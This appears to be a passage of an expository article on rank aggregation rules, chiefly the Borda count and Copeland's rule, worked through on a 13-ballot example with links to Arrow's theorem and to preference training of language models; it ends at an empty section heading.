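# Rank aggregation methods and how the choice of rule changes a collective ranking

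## Ballots, pairwise counts and the properties asked of a ranking rule

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same options into one collective ranking. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, and is also used outside elections. In *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) mention search engines that merge the results of other engines, juries that rank athletes, and decisions that weigh several criteria. AI developers also use it when they train language models on people's choices and when they rank the finished models.

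The mathematical study of rank aggregation goes back to two 18th-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, who disagreed about how to combine votes into a ranking. Later researchers added many more rules. Among the best-known methods today are the Borda count, Copeland's rule and the Kemeny–Young method, along with two statistical models, Mallows and Bradley–Terry. These methods can produce different rankings from the same votes.

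### Thirteen ballots

A ballot is one voter's ranking of the options, first to last. The options may be candidates, answers from a chatbot or whole AI models, and the voter need not be a person. The full collection of ballots is the profile. Here is a profile of 13 ballots on four options, A, B, C and D:

| Number of ballots | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | D | A | B | C |
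| 4 | C | B | D | A |
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | B | C | D | A |
| 1 | C | D | B | A |

The table leaves out who cast which ballot. For any rule that treats all voters alike, the numbers are enough.

The pairwise count for two options is the number of ballots that place the first above the second. Seven ballots place A above B (the five that read DABC and the two that read ABCD) and six place B above A, so the count is 7–6. The margin is the count for one option minus the count for its opponent, in this case 1. Four options make six pairs:

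| Pair | Pairwise count | Margin for the first option | Majority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 7–6 | 1 | A |
| A–C | 7–6 | 1 | A |
| A–D | 2–11 | −9 | D |
| B–C | 8–5 | 3 | B |
| B–D | 7–6 | 1 | B |
| C–D | 8–5 | 3 | C |

Eleven of the 13 voters place D above A. Each of the other contests is close enough that one or two voters could reverse the result by changing their minds.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by a majority, head to head. Such an option can be easy to overlook when only first places are counted. *Voting Methods*, a survey article on electoral procedures, gives an example with 21 voters and four options. Option C gets six first places, while its rivals get eight, seven and none. Yet C beats those rivals head to head by 13–8, 11–10 and 14–7.

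The 13 ballots have no Condorcet winner, because every option loses at least one pairwise comparison. Majorities prefer A to B, B to D, and D to A, which forms a majority cycle. Majorities also prefer A to C and C to D, which forms a second cycle with D over A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, and the cycles appear only when the ballots are added up. Three voters are enough to produce a cycle, with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, and Condorcet described the effect in 1785. Any ranking of A, B and D has to go against at least one of the three majorities in the first cycle, and the rules differ largely in how they decide which one.

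The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite order. DABC and ABCD are at distance 3, because D moves past three options while the others keep their order. DABC and CBDA are at distance 5, because the only pair they order the same way is D above A. With *m* options the largest possible distance is *m*(*m* − 1)/2, which is 6 for four options, so the two biggest blocs in the profile, nine voters out of 13, hold almost exactly opposite views.

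### Five properties

Since rules disagree, theorists compare them by the properties they have. Five matter most here.

The Pareto property, the least controversial, requires the collective ranking to place one option above another whenever every ballot does. The 13 voters are not unanimous about any pair of these four options, so the property does not constrain the collective ranking here.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is much more demanding. It requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how the ballots order those two. Suppose the five DABC voters move D to last place, so their ballots become ABCD. No voter has changed the order of A and B, so under IIA their collective order must stay the same. Boehmer and colleagues use another common form of the condition, which requires that deleting an option leave the order of the remaining ones unchanged. For a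 rule that works on any set of options, the deletion form implies the first, since two profiles that agree on A and B become identical once the other options are deleted. The deletion form is also more directly relevant to a leaderboard where models are added and removed.

Scholars disagree about whether a good rule should satisfy IIA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) reports Gerry Mackie's objection that "irrelevant" is the wrong word for many of the options that the condition excludes. In the 2000 United States presidential election, IIA would require the collective order of Gore and Bush to ignore where voters placed Nader, although Nader was on the ballot and voters had opinions about him. Iain McLean defends the condition because rules that break it invite tactical voting, in which a voter helps a favourite by insincerely ranking its main rival last.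 McLean's argument is strong when voters have a stake in the result, but much weaker when the "voters" are, for example, a fixed set of benchmarks.

Reinforcement requires that if two groups of voters separately reach the same ranking, they also reach it when combined. Some rules can return several tied rankings, so *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) defines the property more exactly. If the two groups have any output rankings in common, the combined group must return exactly those rankings. A rule without this property could rank four answers identically in the European and American halves of a survey but differently in the whole survey.

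The Condorcet property requires a rule to place a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. The 13 ballots have none, so this property, too, doesn't constrain their ranking. For rules that only pick winners, *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) proves that no rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can satisfy both the Condorcet property and reinforcement if it must handle electorates of up to five voters. Rules that return whole rankings can satisfy both, as Kemeny–Young does. What is proved for rules that pick winners therefore may not hold for rules that return rankings.

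The last property is independence of clones. Clones are a group of options that every ballot ranks together, with no outsider between them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone changes neither whether some member of the group wins nor whether any given outsider wins. The property came out of a school election that Tideman (1987) recalls in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*. At the age of 12, he stood for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23–13 in a straight contest. Tideman wrote the condition for winners, so in a ranking it applies only to first place.

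B and C are almost clones, since 12 of the 13 ballots place them side by side and only CDBA puts D between them. The definition requires clones to be adjacent on every ballot, so this profile contains none, and that strictness makes the property a weaker guide to real data. Still, near-duplicates are easy to produce in AI. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give the case of a developer who enters a second, slightly differently fine-tuned version of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They also study a stricter condition, composition consistency, which also requires the rule to pick the best clone from the best group. No rule that returns whole rankings and treats voters alike can satisfy this condition.

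### Arrow's theorem

One might hope for a rule with every reasonable property. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, proved in 1951 that a quite short list is already too long. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the list has five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile, including ballots with ties.
- Social ordering: for every profile it returns a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
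- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it strictly higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows for every pair in every profile.
- IIA, as defined above.

The theorem says that with more than two options, and a finite number of voters, no rule satisfies all five.

The 13 ballots illustrate why. Simple majority voting on each pair meets the Pareto condition and IIA, and it has no dictator, but it produces a cycle on this profile and so fails social ordering. One natural repair is to compare the majorities in the cycle, since D's 11–2 majority over A is much larger than A's 7–6 majority over B. IIA rules this out. Under IIA, the rule must rank A against B using only the 13 voters' preferences on that pair, which aren't enough to show that a cycle exists. Arrow's proof shows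 that any pair-by-pair procedure that always avoids cycles and respects unanimity must copy the strict preferences of one voter.

A ranking rule must therefore give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. Giving up part of the ordering requirement does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict collective preferences must be consistent but ties need not be, the rules that become available give a veto to each member of some fixed group. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual lesson for ranked ballots, that IIA should be weakened so that the order of A and B can depend in part on other options. All the rules named at the start do this, but there are many ways to use the extra information, and Arrow's theorem does not determine which is best.

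Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, have concluded that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The theorem does not establish that. It says that each rule violates some condition on some profile or set of profiles, and it is silent about how often such profiles occur. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a single line, such as left to right or cheap to expensive, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from a favourite point. On profiles of that kind, majority voting yields a proper ranking. (The 13 ballots do contain a cycle, so no arrangement of A, B, C and D along a line fits them.)

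The theorem also applies only to rankings. If voters give grades such as "good" or "poor", an odd number of voters can order the options by their median grades and satisfy all five conditions, restated for grades. This requires voters to mean roughly the same thing by "good". When their standards differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies. The theorem does not account for how often a rule breaks a condition, so a rule that breaks IIA in one profile in a million fails just as one that breaks it constantly does.

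### Two readings of disagreement

Voters can disagree for two quite different reasons, and what a good rule should do with their ballots depends on which reason applies.

On the first view, a correct order exists and each ballot is a noisy report of it, as when doctors rank four diagnoses by likelihood. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to them: if each voter is more likely than not to be right about a question with two answers, and their errors are independent, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. With 13 such voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 77 per cent of the time.

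On this reading, margins matter because they measure the strength of the evidence. If a voter is right with probability *p*, a vote with margin *k* is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as probable when the majority is right as when it is wrong. If *p* is 60 per cent, this ratio is 1.5 for the 7–6 vote for A over B, which is weak evidence, and about 38 for the 11–2 vote for D over A. A true order contains no cycles, so at least one of the three majorities in the cycle must be wrong.

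On the second reading, there is no correct order. The five DABC voters and the four CBDA voters want different things, like people with different interests ranking the same four public policies. The cycle is then a real feature of the group's preferences, and polling more people may not remove it. It makes no sense to ask which ranking is most probably true. The relevant questions are which compromise is fair and which ranking the most people could accept, and these can have different answers.

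*Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, calls the choice of aggregation method itself a value judgment. That is clearly right if ballots express real differences in preference, but only partly right if they are noisy estimates of a true order, because one can test how often each rule recovers a known order from noisy ballots. Researchers disagree about which interpretation fits the alignment of AI systems, and real data may well mix the two, with some annotators careless and others sincerely disagreeing.

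### Preference training and LLM judges

A language model trained only on internet text may produce repetitive or harmful answers. Preference training tunes it further on people's choices between answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer and colleagues described in 2024 as the primary strategy of the leading AI companies. First, people see a prompt with two answers and say which they prefer, though some variants ask them to rank or score more answers. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives each answer a numerical score, so that the scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning tunes the language model to produce answers that score highly.

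Fitting the reward model, the middle step, aggregates the annotators' preferences, often without anyone choosing a rule for it. RLHF methods assume that the choices reflect one true reward function, apart from noise, which is the first reading of disagreement. Conitzer and colleagues warn that if the choices come from people with different values, fitting the model still aggregates their preferences, but in an opaque or flawed way. Suppose A, B, C and D are four answers to one prompt and the 13 voters are annotators. A reward model has to give each answer a single number, and such scores can't represent a cycle. The model must therefore break the cycle somewhere, and the fitting procedure determines where.

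Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It trains the language model directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model, and its objective is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF. DPO still combines the votes into a single model, so the problem of aggregation remains.

The voters can also be LLM judges, which are language models that compare or rank answers in place of people. In constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, developers write a list of principles and show a judge some of them, along with a prompt and two answers labelled (A) and (B). They record the probability that the judge assigns to each label and train a reward model on those probabilities. Developers also use LLM judges to evaluate finished systems. The judge compares two models' answers to the same prompts, and a ranking rule combines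 its verdicts into a league table.

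## The Borda count ranks by average position

Borda wanted to replace the ordinary method, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. He objected that a candidate can win this way even though most voters prefer a rival (*Mathematical derivation of an election system*, English translation, 1953). His method uses each voter's full ranking. With *m* options, an option gets *m* − 1 points from each ballot that ranks it first, *m* − 2 from each ballot that ranks it second, and so on down to 0 for last place. The total is the option's Borda score, and the collective ranking runs from the highest score to the lowest.

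For the 13 ballots, first place is worth 3 points:

| Option | 5 × DABC | 4 × CBDA | 2 × ABCD | 1 × BCDA | 1 × CDBA | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The Borda ranking is DBCA. It is also the ranking by average position, because dividing an option's score by the number of ballots and subtracting the result from *m* gives its mean rank. The mean ranks are 2.31 for D, 2.38 for B, 2.54 for C and 2.77 for A.

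This ranking respects the large majority for D over A but goes against four of the five narrow ones, all except B over C.

### The same score from pairwise counts

On a single ballot, an option's points are the number of options ranked below it, so adding them up over all the ballots gives the sum of the option's pairwise counts. D has 11 votes against A, 6 against B and 5 against C, so its Borda score is 22. In *Borda count in n dimensional issue space*, Feld and Grofman describe the score as the total number of votes an option would get if it faced each of the others in turn.

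Margins also give the Borda ranking. *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) defines an option's score as the sum of its margins, which with *n* ballots equals twice the Borda score minus *n*(*m* − 1). D gets 5, B gets 3, C gets −1 and A gets −7. These scores add up to zero, so options with positive scores are above average. Two profiles with the same margins have the same Borda ranking, even if their ballots differ. The score can also be computed when people have only compared pairs, which connects it to the Bradley–Terry model and to reward learning.

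The Borda ranking is also the ranking that fits the ballots best when distance is measured by squared differences in rank. The distance between a collective ranking and a ballot is found by squaring the difference between each option's two ranks and adding up the squares. Over the 13 ballots, the total is 110 for the Borda ranking, DBCA, and 150 for the reverse order, ACBD. No ranking has a lower total than the Borda ranking. When the squares are expanded, the only part that depends on the collective ranking is −2 times a sum, in which each option's collective rank is multiplied by the total of its ranks on the ballots. The distance is therefore smallest when this sum is largest, which happens when the largest collective rank goes to the option with the largest rank total, the next largest to the next, and so on. This is the order of the mean ranks. Swapping D and B, whose scores differ by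 one point, raises the total only from 110 to 112, so D's lead over B is very small.

### Young's characterisation

In 1974 the economist Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners that meets four conditions:

- Neutrality: if the options swap names, the result swaps names in the same way and is otherwise unchanged.
- Reinforcement: as defined above, but for winners instead of rankings.
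- Faithfulness: when there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- Cancellation: if every pairwise vote is a tie, all the options tie.

The main steps from these conditions to equally spaced points are simple. Let P and Q be two profiles with the same pairwise margins, and let R be Q with every ballot reversed. Combining Q with R ties every pairwise vote, and so does combining P with R, because P and Q have the same margins. By cancellation, each combination is a complete tie, and by reinforcement, adding a complete tie to a profile does not change its winners. P, Q and R together therefore have the same winners as P alone and as Q alone, so the winners depend only on the margins.

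The second step removes cycles. In the profile ABC, BCA, CAB, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives back the same three ballots, so by neutrality all three options tie. Adding or removing such cycles does not change the result. Once every cycle is removed, the margin between two options is the difference between their margin totals, divided by *m*. For B and D in the 13-ballot profile, this is (3 − 5)/4, which puts D ahead by half a vote. On this accounting, the recorded 7–6 majority for B over D comes entirely from the cycles. Faithfulness then establishes that a higher score is better.

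Cancellation is the condition most open to dispute. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, satisfies the other three. With one ballot ABC and one ballot CBA, every pair is tied, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. Plurality violates this by giving A and C one vote each and B none. If first place is worth 2 points, second place *s* and third place 0, the three options tie only when *s* is 1, so cancellation requires equal spacing. But someone might reasonably think that B should win as the compromise, or that a first place deserves extra weight. Both views depend on more than pairwise counts, which cancellation doesn't allow.

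Young's theorem is about winners. In 1981, Nitzan and Rubinstein proved a version for complete rankings in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, replacing faithfulness with a monotonicity condition. Their version also allows individual voters to have cyclic preferences, so it better fits data in which each person judges pairs separately and may contradict themselves.

### Condorcet winners and losers

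The Borda count can fail to put a Condorcet winner first, but it never puts one last. Each ballot adds *m*(*m* − 1)/2 points to the total, so with *n* ballots the average score is *n*(*m* − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than *n*/2 votes against each of its *m* − 1 opponents, so its score is above that average. By the same argument, a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other by a majority, always scores below average and so never wins. Goto and Nakada cite a proof by Okamoto and Sakai that no other rule based on points for positions can guarantee this.

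Two elimination rules use this fact. Nanson's rule removes every option whose score is average or lower, recalculates the scores on the shortened ballots, and repeats. Baldwin's rule removes only the lowest-scoring option each time. A Condorcet winner survives every round under both rules because its score is always above average. The average score in the 13-ballot profile is 19.5, so Nanson's rule drops A and C in the first round, and B then beats D 7–6. Baldwin's rule drops A, then D, and B then beats C 8–5. B wins under both rules, although D has the highest Borda score on the full ballots.

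The University of Melbourne has used these rules in its governance, and the city of Marquette, Michigan, used them in municipal elections until the cost and complexity of counting led to their repeal in 1933. Goto and Nakada note that the rules fail to satisfy reinforcement because of how they treat Condorcet winners.

### Losing options that change the winner

The basic Borda count can deny first place to a candidate that a majority of voters rank first. With three ballots ABC and two ballots BCA, A has three of the five first places but scores 6 to B's 7. The two BCA voters place B two positions above A, which gives B a lead of 4 points on their ballots, while the other three voters place A only one position above B, which gives A a lead of 3.

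This result is defensible, because B is first or second on every ballot and A is last on two, but B wins only because C is on the ballot. Without C, A beats B 3–2. C is next to B on every ballot, which makes it a clone of B, and adding it changes the winner from A to B. Borda therefore fails independence of clones.

Adding clones can make almost any option win a Borda count. If every voter ranks a clone just below the original, the original gains a point from every ballot, while a rival gains a point only from the ballots that already place it above the original. In the 13-ballot profile, one clone of B raises B from 21 to 34 points and D only from 22 to 28. One clone of C makes C the winner, and even A, last on the original count, wins with four clones. The effect is smaller if voters disagree about which copy is better. Anyone who can nominate several slightly worse versions of the same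 option can exploit this.

Removing an option can do as much as adding one. If A drops out of the 13-ballot election, the scores become:

| Option | Score with A | Points lost with A | Score without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| C | 19 | 6 | 13 |
| D | 22 | 11 | 11 |

Removing A changes the ranking from DBCA to BCD. D falls from first to last because half its points came from beating A, even though no voter has changed their mind about B, C or D. This violates the deletion form of IIA. It also shows a drawback of using the size of majorities, since D's large majority over A had put it first.

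### Burying

Under the Borda count, some voters can also get a better result by ranking a strong rival lower than they honestly would, a tactic known as burying. D wins with honest ballots, but the four CBDA voters prefer B to D. If two of them vote CBAD instead, placing D below A, their true last choice, D's score falls to 20 and B wins with 21.

The tactic can fail when too many people use it. The BCDA voter has the same motive, and if all five of these voters bury D, D falls to 17 points but A rises to 21, level with B. With one more point, A would win, even though all five like it least. Burying therefore requires some coordination and some knowledge of how others will vote. According to research that Goto and Nakada summarise, the Baldwin and Nanson rules are less open to manipulation than rules based on points, at least in three-candidate elections.

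### Maskin's defence

Borda seems weakest in that it violates IIA. The economist Eric Maskin (2024) defends it in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, arguing that IIA is too strict because it prevents a rule from considering how strongly voters prefer one option to another.

In one of Maskin's examples, 45 per cent of voters rank the candidates XZY and 55 per cent rank them YXZ. Per 100 voters, X gets 145 points and Y gets 110. If the first group changes its ranking to XYZ, Y rises to 155 and overtakes X. No voter has changed the order of X and Y, so this violates IIA. Maskin thinks the change is justified because the first group's ballots contain information about how strongly those voters prefer X to Y. The preference is probably stronger when they rank Z between X and Y than when they rank Z last.

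His argument for this inference assumes that, before the vote, an observer has no reason to expect any option to differ from the others, in popularity or in any other way. A voter's three levels of satisfaction are then equally likely to belong to X, Y and Z in any order. If the voter ranks Z between X and Y, the gap between X and Y is the full distance from the highest level to the lowest, but if Z is first or last, the gap is only part of that distance. This holds whatever the levels are, so an observer can learn something about intensity from rankings alone.

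Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified IIA. If each voter ranks X and Y in the same order in both of two profiles, with the same number of options between them, then the collective order of X and Y must also be the same in both. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) suggests the name "middle IIA", since a third option matters only when it moves into or out of the middle, between X and Y. The Borda count satisfies the condition because the difference between two options' points on a ballot depends only on how many options lie between them.

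Modified IIA still excludes many familiar rules. Maskin imagines a Republican primary in which 40 per cent of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 35 per cent rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio, and 25 per cent rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump. Trump wins under plurality voting. If the last group moves Rubio to the bottom, Kasich wins, even though Rubio was never between the other two on those voters' ballots. Modified IIA forbids this change of winner, which does not occur under the Borda count because Kasich wins both times.

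Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA together with six other conditions. The rule must accept all profiles of strict rankings, treat voters alike and treat options alike. Moving an option up must never hurt it against another, and must break a tie in its favour. If separate groups all reach the same strict ranking, its top option must also win in the combined group. Finally, a small shift in the shares of voters holding each ranking must not reverse a strict collective preference without passing through a tie. Maskin points out that nearly all standard rules meet these six conditions, so modified IIA is the condition that singles out Borda.

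His proof treats the voters as a continuum and leaves open whether the result holds for a finite number. For three options, Gabriel Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) constructs rules that are far from Borda but still satisfy modified IIA, equal treatment of voters and options, and the Pareto property. For four or more options, Gendler's *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that, with any finite electorate, the only rules that satisfy modified IIA and equal treatment are Borda, Borda with its ranking reversed, and a rule that always declares a tie. Adding the Pareto property leaves only Borda.

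The mathematics is strong, so objections have to target modified IIA itself. One objection concerns comparisons between people. Under Borda, one voter who places X two positions above Y exactly offsets two voters who place Y one position above X. Maskin acknowledges this, and remarks that such comparisons appear in none of his conditions and emerge only from combining them. But the inference about intensity concerns a single voter's likely gaps, and does not show that a two-position gap is worth twice as much as a one-position gap, or that positions mean the same to different people.

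Maskin's claim that modified IIA prevents spoilers also relies on a narrow definition of a spoiler, as an option that changes the order of two others when some voters move it from the bottom of their ballots to the top. In the 13-ballot profile, A's presence makes D the winner instead of B, even though A finishes last. Most people would call A a spoiler, but modified IIA allows this effect because A lies between D and B on the five DABC ballots.

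Clones raise a more serious problem because they undermine the assumption behind inferring intensity from position. If C is a near-copy of B, its position between B and A on a ballot is almost no evidence of how much the voter prefers B to A. Maskin would reply that a society chooses its voting rule before it knows what the options will be, when it can't tell them apart. That is reasonable when nobody controls the list of options, but much less so when the people who nominate them know the rule and can add as many near-copies as they like.

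## Copeland's rule ranks by the number of majority wins

Copeland's rule compares every pair of options by majority vote. An option's Copeland score is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and the rule ranks options from the highest score to the lowest. The size of each majority makes no difference. The rule is named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, who proposed it in a 1951 lecture, although the mystic Ramon Llull had described a version in 1299.

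On the 13 ballots, the scores are:

| Option | Beats | Loses to | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | D | +1 |
| B | C, D | A | +1 |
| C | D | A, B | −1 |
| D | A | B, C | −1 |

A and B tie for first place, and C and D tie for third. The Borda ranking is DBCA, with D first and A last. A also comes last under the Kemeny–Young method, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots. A ties for first here because it beats both B and C, each by 7–6. It loses one point for its 11–2 defeat by D, the same as it would for a one-vote defeat.

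### Pairwise ties

Pairwise ties are possible only with an even number of voters, if every voter ranks every option. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) uses a parameter, α, for the points an option gets from a tie. A win is worth one point and a loss nothing. α is ½ in the usual Copeland rule and 1 in Llull's version. Setting α to ½ gives the same ranking as the Copeland score (wins minus losses), because doubling an option's points and subtracting *m* − 1, where *m* is the number of options, gives that score.

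The choice of α can change the ranking. In an example from *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026), option X beats option Z, and option Y ties with both. With α at ½, X gets 1.5 points, Y gets 1 and Z gets 0.5, so the ranking is X, Y, Z. In Llull's version, where α is 1, X and Y tie for first on 2 points each. With α at 0, Y and Z tie for last on 0 points.

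### Condorcet winners, dominant groups and unanimity

A Condorcet winner always comes first, because it scores *m* − 1, while every other option has lost at least once and so scores at most *m* − 3. Similarly, a Condorcet loser always comes last.

The same argument works for groups. Suppose each of *k* options beats every option outside the group. Even if a member loses all its matches inside the group, it has *m* − *k* wins and *k* − 1 losses, for a score of *m* − 2*k* + 1. An outsider has at least *k* losses and at most *m* − *k* − 1 wins, so it scores at most *m* − 2*k* − 1. Every member therefore finishes above every outsider, so Copeland winners always come from the smallest group that beats all outsiders, called the Smith set. In the 13-ballot profile, the Smith set is all four options, because A beats B and C, both of them beat D, and D beats A.

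Copeland's rule also has the Pareto property. If every voter places X above Y, then any voter who places Y above a third option places X above it too. X therefore does at least as well as Y against every third option and also beats Y directly, so it scores at least two points more than Y.

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) credits Ariel Rubinstein with a characterisation of the rule in 1980. Rubinstein showed that, for tournaments without drawn matches, ranking by wins is the only method that treats all options alike, rewards an option for turning a loss into a win, and ignores matches involving neither option when ordering two options. The last condition is a weaker version of IIA. The order of A and B can depend on how each of them does against D, but not on the result between C and D. Copeland's rule violates IIA itself, because if D drops out, A beats both remaining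 options and no longer shares first place with B.

### Why ties are common

When no pair is tied, only *m* Copeland scores are possible, from *m* − 1 down to −(*m* − 1) in steps of two. A ranking without ties must use all of them, so the top option must have beaten all the others, the second all but the top one, and so on. The majorities then already form a ranking. If the majorities contain a cycle and no pair is tied, at least two options must therefore have the same score.

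Copeland's rule can still pick a single winner when cycles leave no Condorcet winner, but if no pairs are tied, this requires at least five options. *Axiomatic Tools* contains an example. Option P beats three options that form a cycle, those three all beat a fifth option, and the fifth beats P. P wins with a score of 2. If the three options in the cycle withdraw, P loses to the fifth.

Adding voters does not necessarily break a Copeland tie. If 13,000 people voted in the same proportions as the 13, A and B would still tie. An exact tie between two Borda scores, by contrast, usually becomes less likely as the electorate grows. According to *Split Cycle* (2020), the proportion of profiles with three options tied in a cycle at the top does not fall to zero as the number of voters increases.

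In practice the rule needs a tie-break, and the obvious ones use information that the score discards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a rule for AI alignment by Ge and colleagues that ranks by Copeland score and breaks ties by comparing the tied options' margins. On the 13 ballots, comparing margins gives BADC, and so does breaking the ties by Borda score.

### Reinforcement and clones

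Adding a fourteenth voter shows that Copeland's rule fails reinforcement. The 13 ballots leave four rankings tied, ABCD, ABDC, BACD and BADC, because A and B have equal scores, as do C and D. If the new voter, treated as a second group, submits ABCD, that is the only ranking the two groups have in common, so reinforcement requires it to be the result for all 14. But the new ballot doesn't reverse any majority, and both pairs still have equal scores. Such failures require a cycle or a pairwise tie in at least one group. Without either, two groups that reach the same ranking have the same majorities, and combining the groups preserves them all.

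The rule also fails independence of clones. If every voter ranks a copy of D directly below D, B gains a third victory and A a second defeat. B's score rises to 2, A's falls to 0, and B wins alone. Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives* calls this effect crowding, where cloning a losing option changes the winner from one uncloned option to another. Under Borda, by contrast, a clone mainly helps the option it copies.

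*Cloning in Elections* (2014) proves that, under Copeland's rule with an odd number of voters, someone who can clone any options can make a losing option win if and only if it is in the uncovered set. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats, and the uncovered set contains the options that nothing covers. B covers C, because B beats both C and D, and D is the only option C beats, so no amount of cloning can make C win. D is uncovered, because it beats A and neither B nor C does. With two extra copies of A and two of D, each ranked just below the original, D wins with 3 points to 1 for A and 1 for B. Under Borda, one clone of C was enough to make C win.

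*Split Cycle* identifies another protection, immunity to spoilers. If X would win without Y and beats Y head to head, X still wins when Y enters, unless Y wins. This holds because Y's entry gives X one point, the most that any existing option can gain. In the earlier example with three ABC ballots and two BCA ballots, adding C made A lose the Borda election, although A beats C. Under Copeland, A wins with or without C.

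### What the rule gains and loses by ignoring margins

Under Copeland's rule, voters can't raise an option's score by adding votes in a contest it has already won. Under Borda, two of the CBDA voters could make B win by moving D below A on their ballots. This doesn't change the Copeland scores, because D still beats A 9–4. Even if all four CBDA voters do it, D beats A 7–6. If the BCDA voter joins them, A beats D and becomes the Condorcet winner, which is the worst result for all five.

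The rule can still be manipulated. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* proves that, for every α strictly between 0 and 1, it is computationally hard in the worst case to work out whether adding or removing voters or options can make a chosen option win. This holds for all the standard types of such attempts, but the difficulty largely disappears when there are few options or few voters. With four options and 13 ballots, anyone can check the possibilities by hand.

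Copeland's rule gives narrow majorities too much weight because it ignores margins. If one of the two ABCD voters changes to BACD, B beats A 7–6 and becomes the Condorcet winner with a score of 3, while A falls from joint first to joint last with a score of −1. Under Borda, the same change moves one point from A to B, which brings B level with D at the top and leaves A last, as before.

In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) work out how much the vote shares can move before the ranking changes. When the majorities contain no cycles or ties, the limit under Copeland's rule depends on the pair closest to 50–50. Under Borda's rule, it depends on the smallest gap between two options' average ranks.

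They also simulated 3,000 agents who ranked seven options and shared information only with their neighbours in a network. Honest agents held noisy copies of a true ranking, and corrupted agents held its exact reverse. Early on, it took fewer corrupted agents to disturb the Copeland ranking than the Borda ranking. But as the corrupted rankings spread, Copeland had the lower error. This result comes from one simulated setting, but it suggests that a rule can be sensitive to close contests without making larger errors under heavier corruption.

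Whether margins should count depends on what the ballots mean. If they are noisy reports of a true order, larger margins are stronger evidence, and ignoring them discards much of what the voters know. Ignoring margins is easier to justify when their size is misleading, for example because many judges share the same bias, or when the group has agreed that a majority of one should settle a question. AI developers also discard margins when they train a model on only the majority's verdict for each pair of answers.

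### Two meanings of "Copeland"

In statistics and machine learning, "Copeland" sometimes refers to a different score, the total number of individual comparisons that an option wins. Shah and Wainwright (2015) use the name this way in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their estimator adds up an option's wins over all opponents and repeated comparisons, without first finding the majority for each pair. They say it can be viewed as a special case of the Borda count.

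Each of the 13 ballots supplies one comparison for every pair, so these totals are the Borda scores, from 22 for D to 16 for A. If each pair meets only once, as in many sports tournaments, the result of that comparison is also the majority result, so the two meanings coincide.

They also coincide in a later paper that cites this work. Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, asked Google's Gemini which of two research articles was better. They gave the model each pair twice, with the order of the articles reversed, and averaged the verdicts. They then summed each article's averages, which they call "classic Copeland counting". An article scores 1 for winning both comparisons, −1 for losing both and 0 for a split, and Copeland's rule gives the same scores for a majority win, loss and tie. With three comparisons per pair, the rankings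 could differ, because a 3–0 win would count for more than a 2–1 win in the sum of averages but not under Copeland's rule.

The label "Copeland" therefore doesn't reliably identify the method, and a column with that label in a published table of language models can contain Borda scores. A majority-based Copeland score can never exceed the number of opponents, so a higher score must come from a different method.

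### Shah and Wainwright's guarantee

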